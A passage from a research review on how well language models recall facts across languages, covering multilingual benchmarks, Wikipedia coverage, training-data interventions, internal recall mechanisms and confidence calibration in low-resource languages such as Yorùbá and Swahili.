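Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, cover many more languages and subjects. They collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university, professional and licensing exams, and sorted them by how the answer depends on a place:

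- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics or physics.
- Region-conditional questions have answers that vary between countries, such as the voting age.
- Region-anchored questions concern widely documented facts about a place, such as a major war.
- Region-embedded questions concern facts documented mainly in local sources, such as a traditional instrument or a local historical figure.

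GPT-5.5 assigned the categories and translated every question into English, so each model could answer both versions. The table gives averages for the four commercial models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Kind of question | Original language | English translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 77.2% | 75.2% | 2.0 |
| Region-conditional | 73.7% | 68.4% | 5.3 |
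| Region-anchored | 83.8% | 81.7% | 2.1 |
| Region-embedded | 69.3% | 60.8% | 8.5 |

In the original languages, accuracy is 14.5 points lower on locally documented facts than on widely documented ones. For open models, the gap is 14.4 points. Both kinds of question come from the same pool of languages, so general weakness in a language is unlikely to explain the gap.

The categories rely on GPT-5.5's judgment of whether major English reference works document a fact, which nobody checked against an outside measure of availability. GPT-5.5 might have labelled some facts as local partly because it didn't recognize them, so the way facts were chosen could itself lower that category's scores. Two people who repeated the task on 100 questions agreed with GPT-5.5 about 80% of the time, so the categories aren't arbitrary.

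Which language gives better results depends on the model. On the three kinds of question that involve a region, the four commercial models did better in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Of the twenty open models, eighteen did better in English, by up to 11 points. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier test, *MultiLoKo*. They had people write questions from popular Wikipedia pages about local subjects in 31 languages and translate them into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from late 2024, did 6 points better in the local language, while a version of Mixtral, a weaker open model, did 5 points worse.

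The advantage of the original language could mean that the model recalls local facts more easily in the language in which it learned them. Bad translation is the obvious alternative explanation. Nobody checked all of GPT-5.5's translations, and the name of a local dish or custom may be lost in translation. The largest subject in the collection is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Yorùbá grammar may make little sense in English. The difference is only 2 points on region-agnostic questions, so the translations are probably good in general. But local names may still be translated badly, and the difference is largest on locally documented facts.

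Romanou and colleagues also tested whether weak models lose regional facts more than other facts when the language changes. Of the regional questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right in English, it got 57.5% wrong in the original language, compared with 54.2% for region-agnostic questions. Only the 3.3-point difference could reflect special trouble with regional facts. This difference was at most 5.8 points for any model, so most of the loss comes from general difficulty with the language. Larger open models were more accurate, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that size narrows the gap between languages.

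### Facts missing from all the models

If every model fails on a fact in both languages, the cause can't be a problem with just one language. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" when 23 models together do no better than chance (25% with four options) in both English and the original language. Of the widely and locally documented regional questions, 13.6% met this test. The share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria, the highest among countries with many questions. Each country's questions come from different exams, so harder exams may explain some of the differences between countries.

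Models scored significantly below chance on more than half of Nigeria's knowledge-dark questions (15.9 of the 30.0 points), so missing knowledge does not fully explain these failures. Models that knew nothing about a question would guess, and about a quarter of them would be right. Scores significantly below that mean that the models tended to choose the same wrong answer. They may share a false belief, the question may be misleading, or the answer key may be wrong. A shared false belief is worse for honesty than missing knowledge, because a model that holds one has less reason to show doubt.

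The test also provides little evidence about the best models, because most of the 23 are small open ones. If all four commercial models and only one other model answered a question correctly, the group's score would be 5 out of 23, or 22%, and the question would still count as dark.

### Everyday culture in African languages

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) concluded, contrary to the Nigerian study, that language understanding was the dominant limitation. Native speakers of 15 African languages chose pictures of food, objects, places and other everyday subjects. They wrote roughly 500 questions per language, each in both that language and English. Models received each picture with its question and either picked one of four answers or wrote their own.

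On the multiple-choice cultural questions, models scored between 2 and 20 points lower when the question was in the African language. To measure the effect of language alone, Tonja and colleagues used two existing text-only tests, one of general knowledge and one of whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on these tests fell by about 11 to 47 points. Because these drops were larger than those on the cultural questions, the researchers concluded that language was the bigger problem.

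Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the kind of fact tested. Everyday culture is common in web text, they argue, so models know most of it and fail mainly because of the language of the question. Official statistics are scarce in that text, so models know few of them in any language and changing the language makes little difference. The grid makes this plausible, since a model that doesn't know a fact in English can't forget it when asked in Yorùbá. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, also found that the kind of fact matters. Scores on translated exams helped predict results on Swedish exams but didn't clearly help predict results on facts about Sweden.

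But this explanation holds only if models know everyday African culture well, and the evidence that they do is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Tonja and colleagues tested, got only 38% right in English when it had to write its own answers. Some of those failures may come from not recognizing the picture. But in the exam questions from 91 languages, models did worst on the category that includes local cuisine, customs and instruments.

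Model strength and the choice of comparison explain the disagreement better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.4 points lower in the African languages than in English on the multiple-choice questions and no lower on the open ones, so even in this study language was a minor problem for the strongest model. The larger losses came from small open models. Tonja and colleagues also compare only drops from English to an African language, which don't measure what a model doesn't know in English. Gemini got 21% of the multiple-choice questions wrong in English, nearly nine times the drop from changing language. By the standard of the Nigerian study, the two results agree for strong models, since most of the failures already occur in English.

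### Facts from a single Wikipedia

None of these three studies records whether Wikipedia or Wikidata contains the facts in its questions, or in which languages. The Nigerian study compares whole languages by article count, and the exam study relies on GPT-5.5's judgment of what English sources cover. A fact that models miss may therefore be absent from every Wikipedia edition, or it may have a good article that the models failed to use.

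Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, came closer to separating language from missing knowledge by choosing questions according to Wikipedia coverage. They wrote 384 questions from articles that existed in only one of 12 Wikipedias, such as a German article on the actor who dubs Brad Pitt. People checked the translations into the other 11 languages. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Pro (early 2025) answered correctly in the original language, it also answered about 65% correctly in other languages. Transfer was easier between languages that share a script.

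They also tested a related model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with progressively stronger hints. It transferred 62% of the facts with no hint, 70% when told the article's language, 76% when also given its title, and 96% when given its text. The text was in the original language, so the model could evidently read the question, carry the fact across and write the answer. Without the text, it lacked access to something it had learned. The Nigerian experiment couldn't make this distinction between language ability and access to knowledge, although none of the 12 languages here is African and all have far more text than Yorùbá.

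Even this design doesn't measure the effect of a missing article. Every question concerns a subject without an article in the other 11 languages, so there is no comparison group of similar subjects that do have one. Some of the 35% that Gemini 2.0 Pro failed to transfer would probably have failed even if the articles had existed, because models also give inconsistent answers about subjects that every edition covers.

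## Whether encyclopedia coverage itself explains the differences

Afolabi and colleagues found that accuracy was mostly lower in languages with smaller Wikipedias, while Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no such relation across 30 languages. Neither result isolates Wikipedia's effect, because languages with small Wikipedias differ from those with large ones in many other ways. Some researchers have therefore studied individual facts and articles, looking at how often a fact appears in a model's training text or how long an article is.

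### How often a fact appears in the training text

Developers rarely publish their models' training text, but the open model OLMo-7B was trained on a public, mostly English collection called Dolma. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, such as the capital of France. To measure a fact's frequency in a language, they counted the documents in all of Dolma, not only Wikipedia, that contain both the subject and the answer as that language spells them. A document with "France" and "Paris" counts for both English and French, but the results hardly changed when they left out facts with shared spellings.

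The model recalled frequent facts more often. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and its chance of being recalled was weak after 41 billion tokens of training, had reached 0.95 by about 125 billion, and was 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

Frequency is much worse at predicting which individual facts a model will recall. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency cutoff that best separated recalled facts from missed ones. The best Arabic cutoff, which predicts recall for facts in at least 3,485 documents, was right 83% of the time. But the model recalled only 210 of the 1,197 Arabic facts, so predicting failure every time would have been right on just one fewer fact. In the version without shared spellings, the cutoff improves on always predicting the same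 outcome by about 5 points in Spanish and by no more than 2 in the other 11 languages. A cutoff can miss a gradual trend, and the share of facts recalled does rise with frequency within each language. Still, part of the 0.93 must come from comparing English, where most facts are common and the model does well, with languages where neither is true.

The model still recalled some facts below the cutoff, including 209 of the 210 correct Arabic answers. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. As evidence, they show that the model's internal representations of these questions were closer to those of their English versions than was the case for questions about the rare facts it missed. Much of this transfer happened early, with recall of these facts in Arabic, Greek and Korean passing 60% within the first 20,000 of 400,000 training steps.

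The carried-over facts are mostly of a few kinds, and many are about continents and religions. Languages in non-Latin scripts also gained some facts about musical instruments and manufacturers, while languages in the Latin alphabet gained a wider range, including facts about people's citizenship. Liu and colleagues probably overestimate transfer, because there are few continents and a model will sometimes guess the right one. Facts in Arabic also count as "rare" if they appear in fewer than 3,485 documents, so the model could have learned some of them from Arabic text.

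### Longer articles and who gets the credit

Article length is a more direct measure of encyclopedia coverage. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages who had invented or discovered 21 things with rival national claimants, and collected 75,896 answers. Models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% in other languages. They named dominant figures such as Newton and Bell almost every time in every language.

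To test whether longer articles explain this home advantage, the researchers measured the size of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language. Across 588 combinations of claimant and language, article size had a correlation of only 0.20 with how often models named the claimant. Asking in a claimant's own language multiplied the odds of being named by 1.59, or by 1.50 after adjusting for article size. If models name a claimant half the time in other languages, they would name it 61% of the time in its own language by the first estimate and 60% by the second. Article size had no clear effect of its own (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.37).

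The test may understate the effect of coverage. Guey and colleagues report finding articles for only 42 of the 49 claimants, which would give 504 combinations instead of 588. The missing seven were mostly prominent English-speaking or German figures. If the analysis treated them as having no article, it paired some of the most frequently named people with the least coverage, which would weaken the correlation. Article size in bytes is also a poor way to compare languages, since a Russian letter takes two bytes and an English letter takes one. Popov's own article may also be the wrong one to measure, because a model could learn to credit him from the Russian article on radio.

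The results provide little evidence about accuracy, because these disputes have no agreed answer and a reply that names both Popov and Marconi counts for both. A model could also name Popov every time and still get his birth year wrong. The study therefore weakens one explanation for the home advantage, but it doesn't rule out that a longer article leaves a model better informed about its subject. Its clearest result on honesty is that only 4.6% of answers presented one claimant as the settled inventor without mentioning a rival or a dispute, although the share reached 23.6% for insulin.

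### How a fact known in English gets lost

Researchers look at a language model's internal states to see why it can learn a fact from English text and still fail to give it in another language. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can copy these numbers from one run into another to learn what they represent.

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested how three multilingual models recall facts. In one kind of test, the model received "France's capital is" in English and, separately, the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". The researchers copied the model's internal numbers for the last token of the English prompt into the Spanish run. At certain layers, this tended to make the model answer with the English "Berlin" instead of the Spanish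 "Berlín". The copied numbers set the language of the answer, while the subject, Germany, still came from the Spanish prompt.

Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent the subject and the relation (here, "capital of") similarly across languages, but that how they extract the answer depends on the language. In two of the three models, information about the relation reached the last token before information about the language. They examined only facts the models got right, so their experiments can't explain failures.

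In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined failures by giving Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, 2,862 facts in six languages and checking which word it would have produced if it had stopped at each layer. When it answered correctly in Japanese, the English answer usually appeared first, around layer 21, and the Japanese word overtook it only in the last layers. The model answered 21.3% of the examples correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, it had formed the right English answer but didn't translate it correctly into the language of the question. von Rad and colleagues describe a similar case in Spanish, in which "London" ranked high inside the model and "Londres" did not.

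In the other 78.3% of errors, the right English answer was never the model's leading candidate, but the model may still have stored the fact. When an English prompt asks about Thailand's religion, for example, the leading candidate may be "religion" in the middle layers and "Buddhism" in later ones. The model reached this intermediate step in 43% of English prompts but only 33% of prompts in other languages, so it often seems to have failed to identify what kind of answer was needed.

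Lu and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal numbers to strengthen both steps. One adjustment pushed the model towards the state it is in when translating, which raised the share of correct English answers it converted properly from 40% to 68%. The other strengthened recall, and together they raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by nearly 38 in the weakest language. Neither adjustment supplied any of the missing answers, so the model must already have stored many facts it appeared to lack. But showing it five worked examples also helped, which suggests that some failures came from not recognizing the task. Models tuned to answer questions may have less of this problem.

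Models also recover some facts through *cross-lingual exploration*, in which they approach a question through other languages before answering. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), accuracy in Chinese rose from 37% when the model worked only in Chinese to 58% with exploration. English accuracy also rose, from 67% to 73%, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

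If the model has already learned a fact from English text, any kind of Yorùbá text might help mainly by teaching it the Yorùbá names of things.

### What varies along with coverage

The size of a language's Wikipedia edition only partly predicts how well a model trained solely on Wikipedia recalls facts in that language. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) tested one such model, multilingual BERT, on fill-in-the-blank facts in 53 languages. Accuracy correlated moderately with an edition's article count (0.43) and the total size of its article summaries (0.51), but much more strongly with the number of tokens in the answer (−0.81). Cebuano, despite its millions of bot-written articles, scored 5.1%, less than half the score for Afrikaans.

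The number of tokens matters because a model that splits a name into four tokens has to get all four right. The table shows how much this affects Japanese.

| | Italian | Japanese | Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all facts | 16.9% | 1.3% | 12.1% |
| Accuracy on facts with one-token answers | 15.3% | 15.3% | 17.0% |
| Number of one-token answers | 1,675 | 126 | 498 |

When the answer is a single token, the model scores as well in Japanese as in Italian. Its low overall score in Japanese therefore seems to come mostly from how it splits Japanese names, rather than from gaps in the Japanese Wikipedia. But tokenization partly depends on coverage, because developers usually build a model's list of tokens from its training text, and a language with little text gets fewer whole words on the list. Adjusting for tokenization could therefore hide some of the harm from thin coverage.

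Script is another confounder, since most of the largest Wikipedias use the Latin alphabet. Goldman and colleagues tested facts that each appeared in only one Wikipedia edition. Facts transferred between Indonesian and European languages about as well as among the European languages, though Indonesian shares their alphabet but isn't related to them. Of the facts that Gemini 2.0 Pro got right in Portuguese, it got only 23.5% right in Japanese.

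The total amount of text in a language is harder to separate from Wikipedia's size. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) asked three models about grammar, such as whether adjectives come before nouns in a given language. They tested which of eight characteristics best predicted accuracy across 100 languages. Wikipedia article count was the best predictor for all three models. But for GPT-4o its importance score was 0.148, against 0.125 for a general ranking of digital resources that draws partly on Wikipedia. Arčon and colleagues describe the result as an association, not a cause. The study also measured what models know about a language, which may differ from how well they answer in it.

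The number of speakers was not among the eight characteristics. It can affect a model only indirectly, through how much people write in the language and how much attention developers give it. Japanese scored far lower than Afrikaans in the table, although it has many times more speakers.

An entity's fame may be the most serious confounder. Editors tend to write about well-known people and places first, and these also get more coverage in English and on the rest of the web. Models would therefore do better on subjects with a Yorùbá article even if that article were not in their training data.

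### Removing facts from the Persian training text

The best way to deal with these confounders is to change the training text and keep everything else the same. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, did this with Persian. They further trained a small English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, with some English mixed in to preserve what it had already learned. They made several versions of the Persian text, each with different sentences removed, and tested the resulting models on 500 facts about 437 subjects. Each question had five possible answers, chosen to be hard to tell apart without knowing the fact.

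| Persian text used in training | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% |
| All of it | 0% | 46.6% |
| No sentences containing both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| No sentences naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences removed, but none about the facts | 7.8% | 47.2% |

Training on all the Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Removing every sentence that named the subjects eliminated 14.2 of those points, about 70% of the gain. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower accuracy, so the loss came from the missing information rather than from having less Persian text. The remaining 6.4 points are a rough estimate of what transfer from English contributed.

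More mentions in English helped but didn't make up for the missing Persian text. For subjects with one to ten million mentions in the English text, the model trained without their names in Persian correctly answered 51% of the questions in Persian that it got right in English. With the Persian text intact, the figure was 82%. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, transfer from English to Persian was close to chance.

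Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with about 196,000 for globally known subjects. Oji and colleagues report that 25% of the facts the model got right in English transferred for the Persian subjects, compared with 41.5% for the globally known ones. But the model got only about 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts right in English, so the 25% is about six facts. The low English score is more reliable than the transfer rate, which can only be measured on facts the model had learned.

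In another version, the researchers replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that named the subject but gave none of the tested facts. Accuracy fell to 28.0%, 4.4 points lower than with no mention at all. That difference is 22 questions and could be partly chance. If the effect is real, articles that say almost nothing about their subjects, like many written by bots, could do some harm.

The experiment provides good evidence that text about a subject in the language of the question improves accuracy, at least for one small model and one language written in a different script from English. It doesn't show that the text has to come from an encyclopedia, because the researchers removed the subjects' names from all the Persian web text.

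### Designs that would isolate Wikipedia

Researchers could use the same method to measure Wikipedia's contribution by removing only the Wikipedia articles in one language and their copies on other sites. They would train one model with the articles, one without them, and one with the same amount of other text in their place. If the third model handled the language as well as the first but knew fewer facts, the difference in knowledge would come from what the articles say.

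Zhao and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison. Multilingual BERT, trained only on Wikipedia, scored higher in most languages than XLM-R, a larger model trained on a larger collection of web text. Multilingual BERT scored 18.2% in Indonesian and 5.6% in Czech, while XLM-R scored 14.0% and 1.2%. XLM-R did better in Hindi, Japanese and Thai. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia contains more of the tested facts. But the test questions came largely from Wikipedia, and the two models split words differently, so the training text may not be the only reason.

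Researchers could also compare a model's accuracy on subjects with and without an article in a given language, using its accuracy in English to adjust for fame. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of Yorùbá questions about towns with a Yorùbá article and 20% about towns without one. If it scores 60% and 50% on the same two groups in English, fame probably explains 10 points of the 20-point gap in Yorùbá, and the article explains the other 10. This assumes that fame raises accuracy equally in both languages.

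Zhao and colleagues searched each language's Wikipedia for passages containing both the subject and the answer of a fact. Multilingual BERT correctly answered some questions even when that language's Wikipedia had no such passage. Many of these were easy to guess, such as who owns Sega Sports R&D, but some in Albanian, Slovenian and Galician were not. The model probably learned those answers from text in other languages. The search doesn't measure how much a passage would have helped.

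A sudden change in an edition offers another test. A bot may add thousands of articles in a few weeks, or Wikimedia may close an edition, as it did with the Greenlandic one. Researchers could compare models trained before and after the change, both on the affected subjects and on similar unaffected ones. Bots are useful because they often work through a list of places or species instead of starting with the famous ones. But developers usually change much else between two versions of a model, and some of those changes may affect one group of subjects more than the other.

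Researchers can avoid the problem of fame by using invented people. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes training a model on made-up people's dates of birth and death and places of residence in one language, then asking about them in another. Because nothing else has been written about these people, researchers know exactly how much text about each one the model was trained on, and in which language. They could write one short Yorùbá article about some people, ten about others, and only an English one about the rest. However, a model may learn a short list of facts added late in training differently from facts scattered through an encyclopedia it was trained on at the start.

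## Whether models know when they are wrong, language by language

If a missing article lowers a model's accuracy, it also makes the model less honest, unless the model's confidence falls to match. Two of the earlier tests suggest that confidence may not fall far enough. GPT-4o declined hardly any more of FactNet's questions in the lowest tier than in the top one, and Llama 3.1 8B leaned much more towards "true" in Korean. Other researchers have measured confidence directly in many languages, but they haven't checked whether Wikipedia or Wikidata covers the facts in their questions. Their studies can therefore show that confidence is less reliable in a language with a small Wikipedia, but not that the small Wikipedia is the reason.

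### Three ways to score confidence

Researchers usually measure a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question as the probability it assigns to the letter it chooses. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question ten times and count how often it gives the same answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 45 right. On the other 40 it is 50% confident and gets 20 right.

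Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the first group, confidence is 90% and accuracy is 75%, a difference of 15 points. In the second, both are 50%. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. An ECE of zero would mean perfect calibration.

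AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the example scores 0.63.

The third measure comes from *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026). It is the largest share of questions a model can answer in another language, starting with those it is most confident about, without exceeding its English error rate. If the model in the example is wrong on 25% of questions in English, it can answer the 60 questions on which it is 90% confident, because it gets 25% of those wrong. Adding the other 40 would raise its error rate to 35%, so its score is 60%.

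A model can score perfectly on one of these measures and fail the others. The model described earlier, which is right 30% of the time and attaches 30% confidence to every answer, has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't answer any questions if held to an English error rate below 70%. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar case by giving every answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy, which produced an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

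*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA3 on four-option exam questions in 15 languages. The model was better calibrated in Yorùbá than in French or German, mainly because it had low confidence in nearly all its Yorùbá answers. Its expected calibration error was 8% in Yorùbá, 14% in French and 26% in German. But it got only 27% of the Yorùbá questions right, when guessing would get 25%, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than in French (AUROC 0.58 against 0.71).

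### Sixteen African languages

Grimbly tested ten open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families. The main test has 500 four-option exam questions, which professionals translated into 16 African languages, including Yorùbá, Hausa, Igbo and Swahili. Most results are averages over seven of the models, all released in 2024 or 2025. These seven answered 69% of the questions correctly in English and 35% in the African languages. Their confidence was also a much poorer guide to which answers were right in the African languages (AUROC 0.60) than in English (0.82).

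The models' confidence also stayed too high. On questions with usable replies, accuracy was 71% in English and 36% in the African languages, while expected calibration error was 23 points in English and 43 in the African languages. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, average confidence fell from about 94% in English to 79% in the African languages, a drop of only 15 points compared with 35 for accuracy.

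A model's confidence may rank answers badly in Yorùbá because the model is poor at judging its Yorùbá answers, or because the questions are harder for it in Yorùbá. Grimbly tried to separate these explanations by changing the English questions used for comparison.

| English questions in the comparison | AUROC in African languages minus AUROC in English |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.015 |
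| Only the hardest, with the same questions in both | −0.046 |
| All questions, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.191 |

Restricting English to its hardest questions nearly removes the gap because it lowers the English AUROC, which is only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. On the full test, much of the English score comes from telling easy questions from hard ones, since the model is more confident on the easy ones and usually gets them right. The hardest questions are mostly ones that models get wrong, often confidently. Discarding correct English answers at random to match accuracy leaves the gap at about 0.22, so the English score drops because of the kind of question, not the lower share of right answers.

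To compare languages at equal difficulty, Grimbly kept the easy questions, rated each question by how often 5,226 other models got it wrong in English, divided the questions into ten bands, compared the languages within each band, and averaged the results. Between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on how difficulty was rated and the bands were weighted. But a question that is easy in English may not be easy in Yorùbá. In the four easiest bands, accuracy in the African languages was 46 to 56 points lower than in English, and the AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest. This comparison therefore can't show whether the remaining gap comes from poorer self-assessment or from questions that are harder in the African languages, though a Yorùbá speaker has the same trouble knowing which answers to trust in either case.

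By answering only when they were most confident, the models could match their English error rate on just 7.6% of the African-language questions (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). The highest share was about 20%, in Swahili. Even if their confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the average would have risen only to 51%, because the models are so much less accurate in these languages than in English. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in English and 35 right in Yorùbá. With a perfect ranking, it could answer the 35 it gets right plus 15 it gets wrong before reaching its English error rate of 30%, for a total of 50. Lower accuracy thus accounts for the fall from 100% to about 51%, and poor ranking for the further fall to 7.6%.

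Recalibration can't raise the share of answerable questions above 7.6% if it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Grimbly used Platt scaling, a standard method that converts each confidence figure into a new one, so that 90% might become 40% and 70% might become 33%. Because this keeps the order, the model would answer the same questions first and make the same mistakes. The ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of answerable questions barely changed, at 7.5%. Showing the new figures would still be more honest, because a Yorùbá speaker could see that most answers are doubtful, though not which ones.

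Larger models didn't narrow the gap. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. Machine-translating the African-language questions into English closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap at equal difficulty, so part of that gap came from difficulty understanding the questions. All the questions were originally in English, so local questions might give a different result.

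### Seven widely used languages

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that language matters for calibration even after adjusting for accuracy. They gave 23 open models 1,000 exam questions in each of English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, choosing questions that need no cultural knowledge. The models' calibration error was significantly lower in English than in every other language except French.

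Accuracy explained a good part of the differences in calibration error between languages. But language still predicted calibration error when accuracy was added to a regression that also included the model and the method of measuring confidence. For AUROC, the remaining effect of language was weaker.

This seems to conflict with one of Grimbly's results. When Grimbly restricted English to its hardest questions, calibration error was 0.09 lower in the African languages than in English. But the two studies control for accuracy differently. Grimbly matched it by selecting English questions that models tend to get confidently wrong, which makes English look badly calibrated. Terranova and colleagues kept all the questions and adjusted for accuracy afterwards. Grimbly also found English better calibrated when comparing all the questions.

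The studies also share only one language, English. Their models are similar in size and partly from the same families, so they are unlikely to be the main reason the results differ. Accuracy varies less among French, German and Japanese than between English and Wolof, which leaves less for an accuracy adjustment to explain. The two studies don't really conflict, and both find English ahead when models answer the same questions in every language. Neither shows that a model is worse at judging its own answers in another language when the questions are equally hard for it in both. Terranova and colleagues adjust for how many questions a model gets right, but not for which questions it gets right.

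### Larger and newer models

The best recent evidence comes from decision models, which developers tune to choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. Software can act on a confident answer and pass a doubtful one to a person. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open decision models of 26 to 57 billion parameters in 14 languages. For each model, they found the confidence cutoff above which its English answers were right 95% of the time and used the same cutoff in the other languages. The table gives averages for six of the languages.

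| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English | Accuracy above the English cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |

Across the 13 languages other than English, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3, while on reasoning tasks both fell by 1.4. These figures probably understate the gap because language models had translated a fifth of the non-English questions, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on those, compared with 4.1 on questions that people translated or wrote.

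These losses are much smaller than those in Grimbly's study, partly because many of the tasks are easier. AUROC averaged 0.89 in English and 0.87 in the other languages. Keeping accuracy at 95% in Tamil would still mean accepting only 60% of the answers, compared with 85% in English.

The size of a language's Wikipedia can't explain all of this. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6, even though the Tamil Wikipedia is the same for all of them. Du and colleagues also found that models built on the same base differed in how well their confidence tracked accuracy, so later tuning seems to matter too.

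Commercial models can also be too cautious outside English. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, on voice assistant requests in 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted, such as the time or an alarm, and the software acted only if the model was at least 90% confident. When someone asked the time, gpt-6-luna chose the right option with 98% confidence in English but only 52% in Swahili, so the Swahili request would have gone to a person.

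Even among requests that a model understood correctly in both languages, the English version passed the cutoff more often, by 9 to 12 points on average. The gap was 25 to 33 points when native speakers of African languages had written the requests and the English versions were translations. Gpt-6-luna's calibration error was still about the same in all the languages. Where its accuracy was lower, its confidence was lower by roughly the same amount, but Swahili speakers had more of their correctly understood requests handed to a person.

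This doesn't contradict the overconfidence that Du and colleagues found, because the tasks differ. When Yao and colleagues asked gpt-6-luna whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate among its confident answers reached 29% in Urdu. Recognizing a request for the time also takes no encyclopedic knowledge, so the results on voice requests are weak evidence of how models handle factual questions.

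Zhou and colleagues found that, in a reading test covering 122 languages, LLaMA3's AUROC tended to be higher in languages with a larger share of the web pages in Common Crawl (correlation 0.66). The test supplied the passage containing the answer, so gaps in the model's knowledge are unlikely to explain this. LLaMA3 is probably worse at reading languages with little text, and a larger Wikipedia would help mainly by adding text.

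### Confidence in words

Most chatbot users see only the model's words, which can be less reliable than its internal probabilities. When Grimbly asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error of those percentages in the African languages was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for the internal probabilities. In English the two errors were equal.

Terranova and colleagues also found that when models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was the worst calibrated of the signals they tested. Models favoured multiples of five, and sometimes stated less than 25% on questions with four options, where a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. Phrases such as "probably" were better calibrated. When models had to write an answer instead of picking a letter, these phrases were also better calibrated than the average probability the model assigned to the words in its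 answer, which partly measures how fluent the answer is.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how well the certainty models express matches their accuracy. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024, 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers, half confident and half hedged, because models seldom comment on their own certainty unprompted. Native or advanced speakers then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded.

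Of the answers that GPT-4o worded with near-total certainty, 11% were wrong in English, 18% in Mandarin, and 15% or 16% in the other three languages. GPT-4o also used such wording more often in Mandarin (80% of answers) than in English (42%). Multiplying the two rates shows that about 5% of all English answers and 14% of all Mandarin answers were both wrong and worded this way. This gap is larger than the gap in accuracy, which was 81% in English and 76% in Mandarin.

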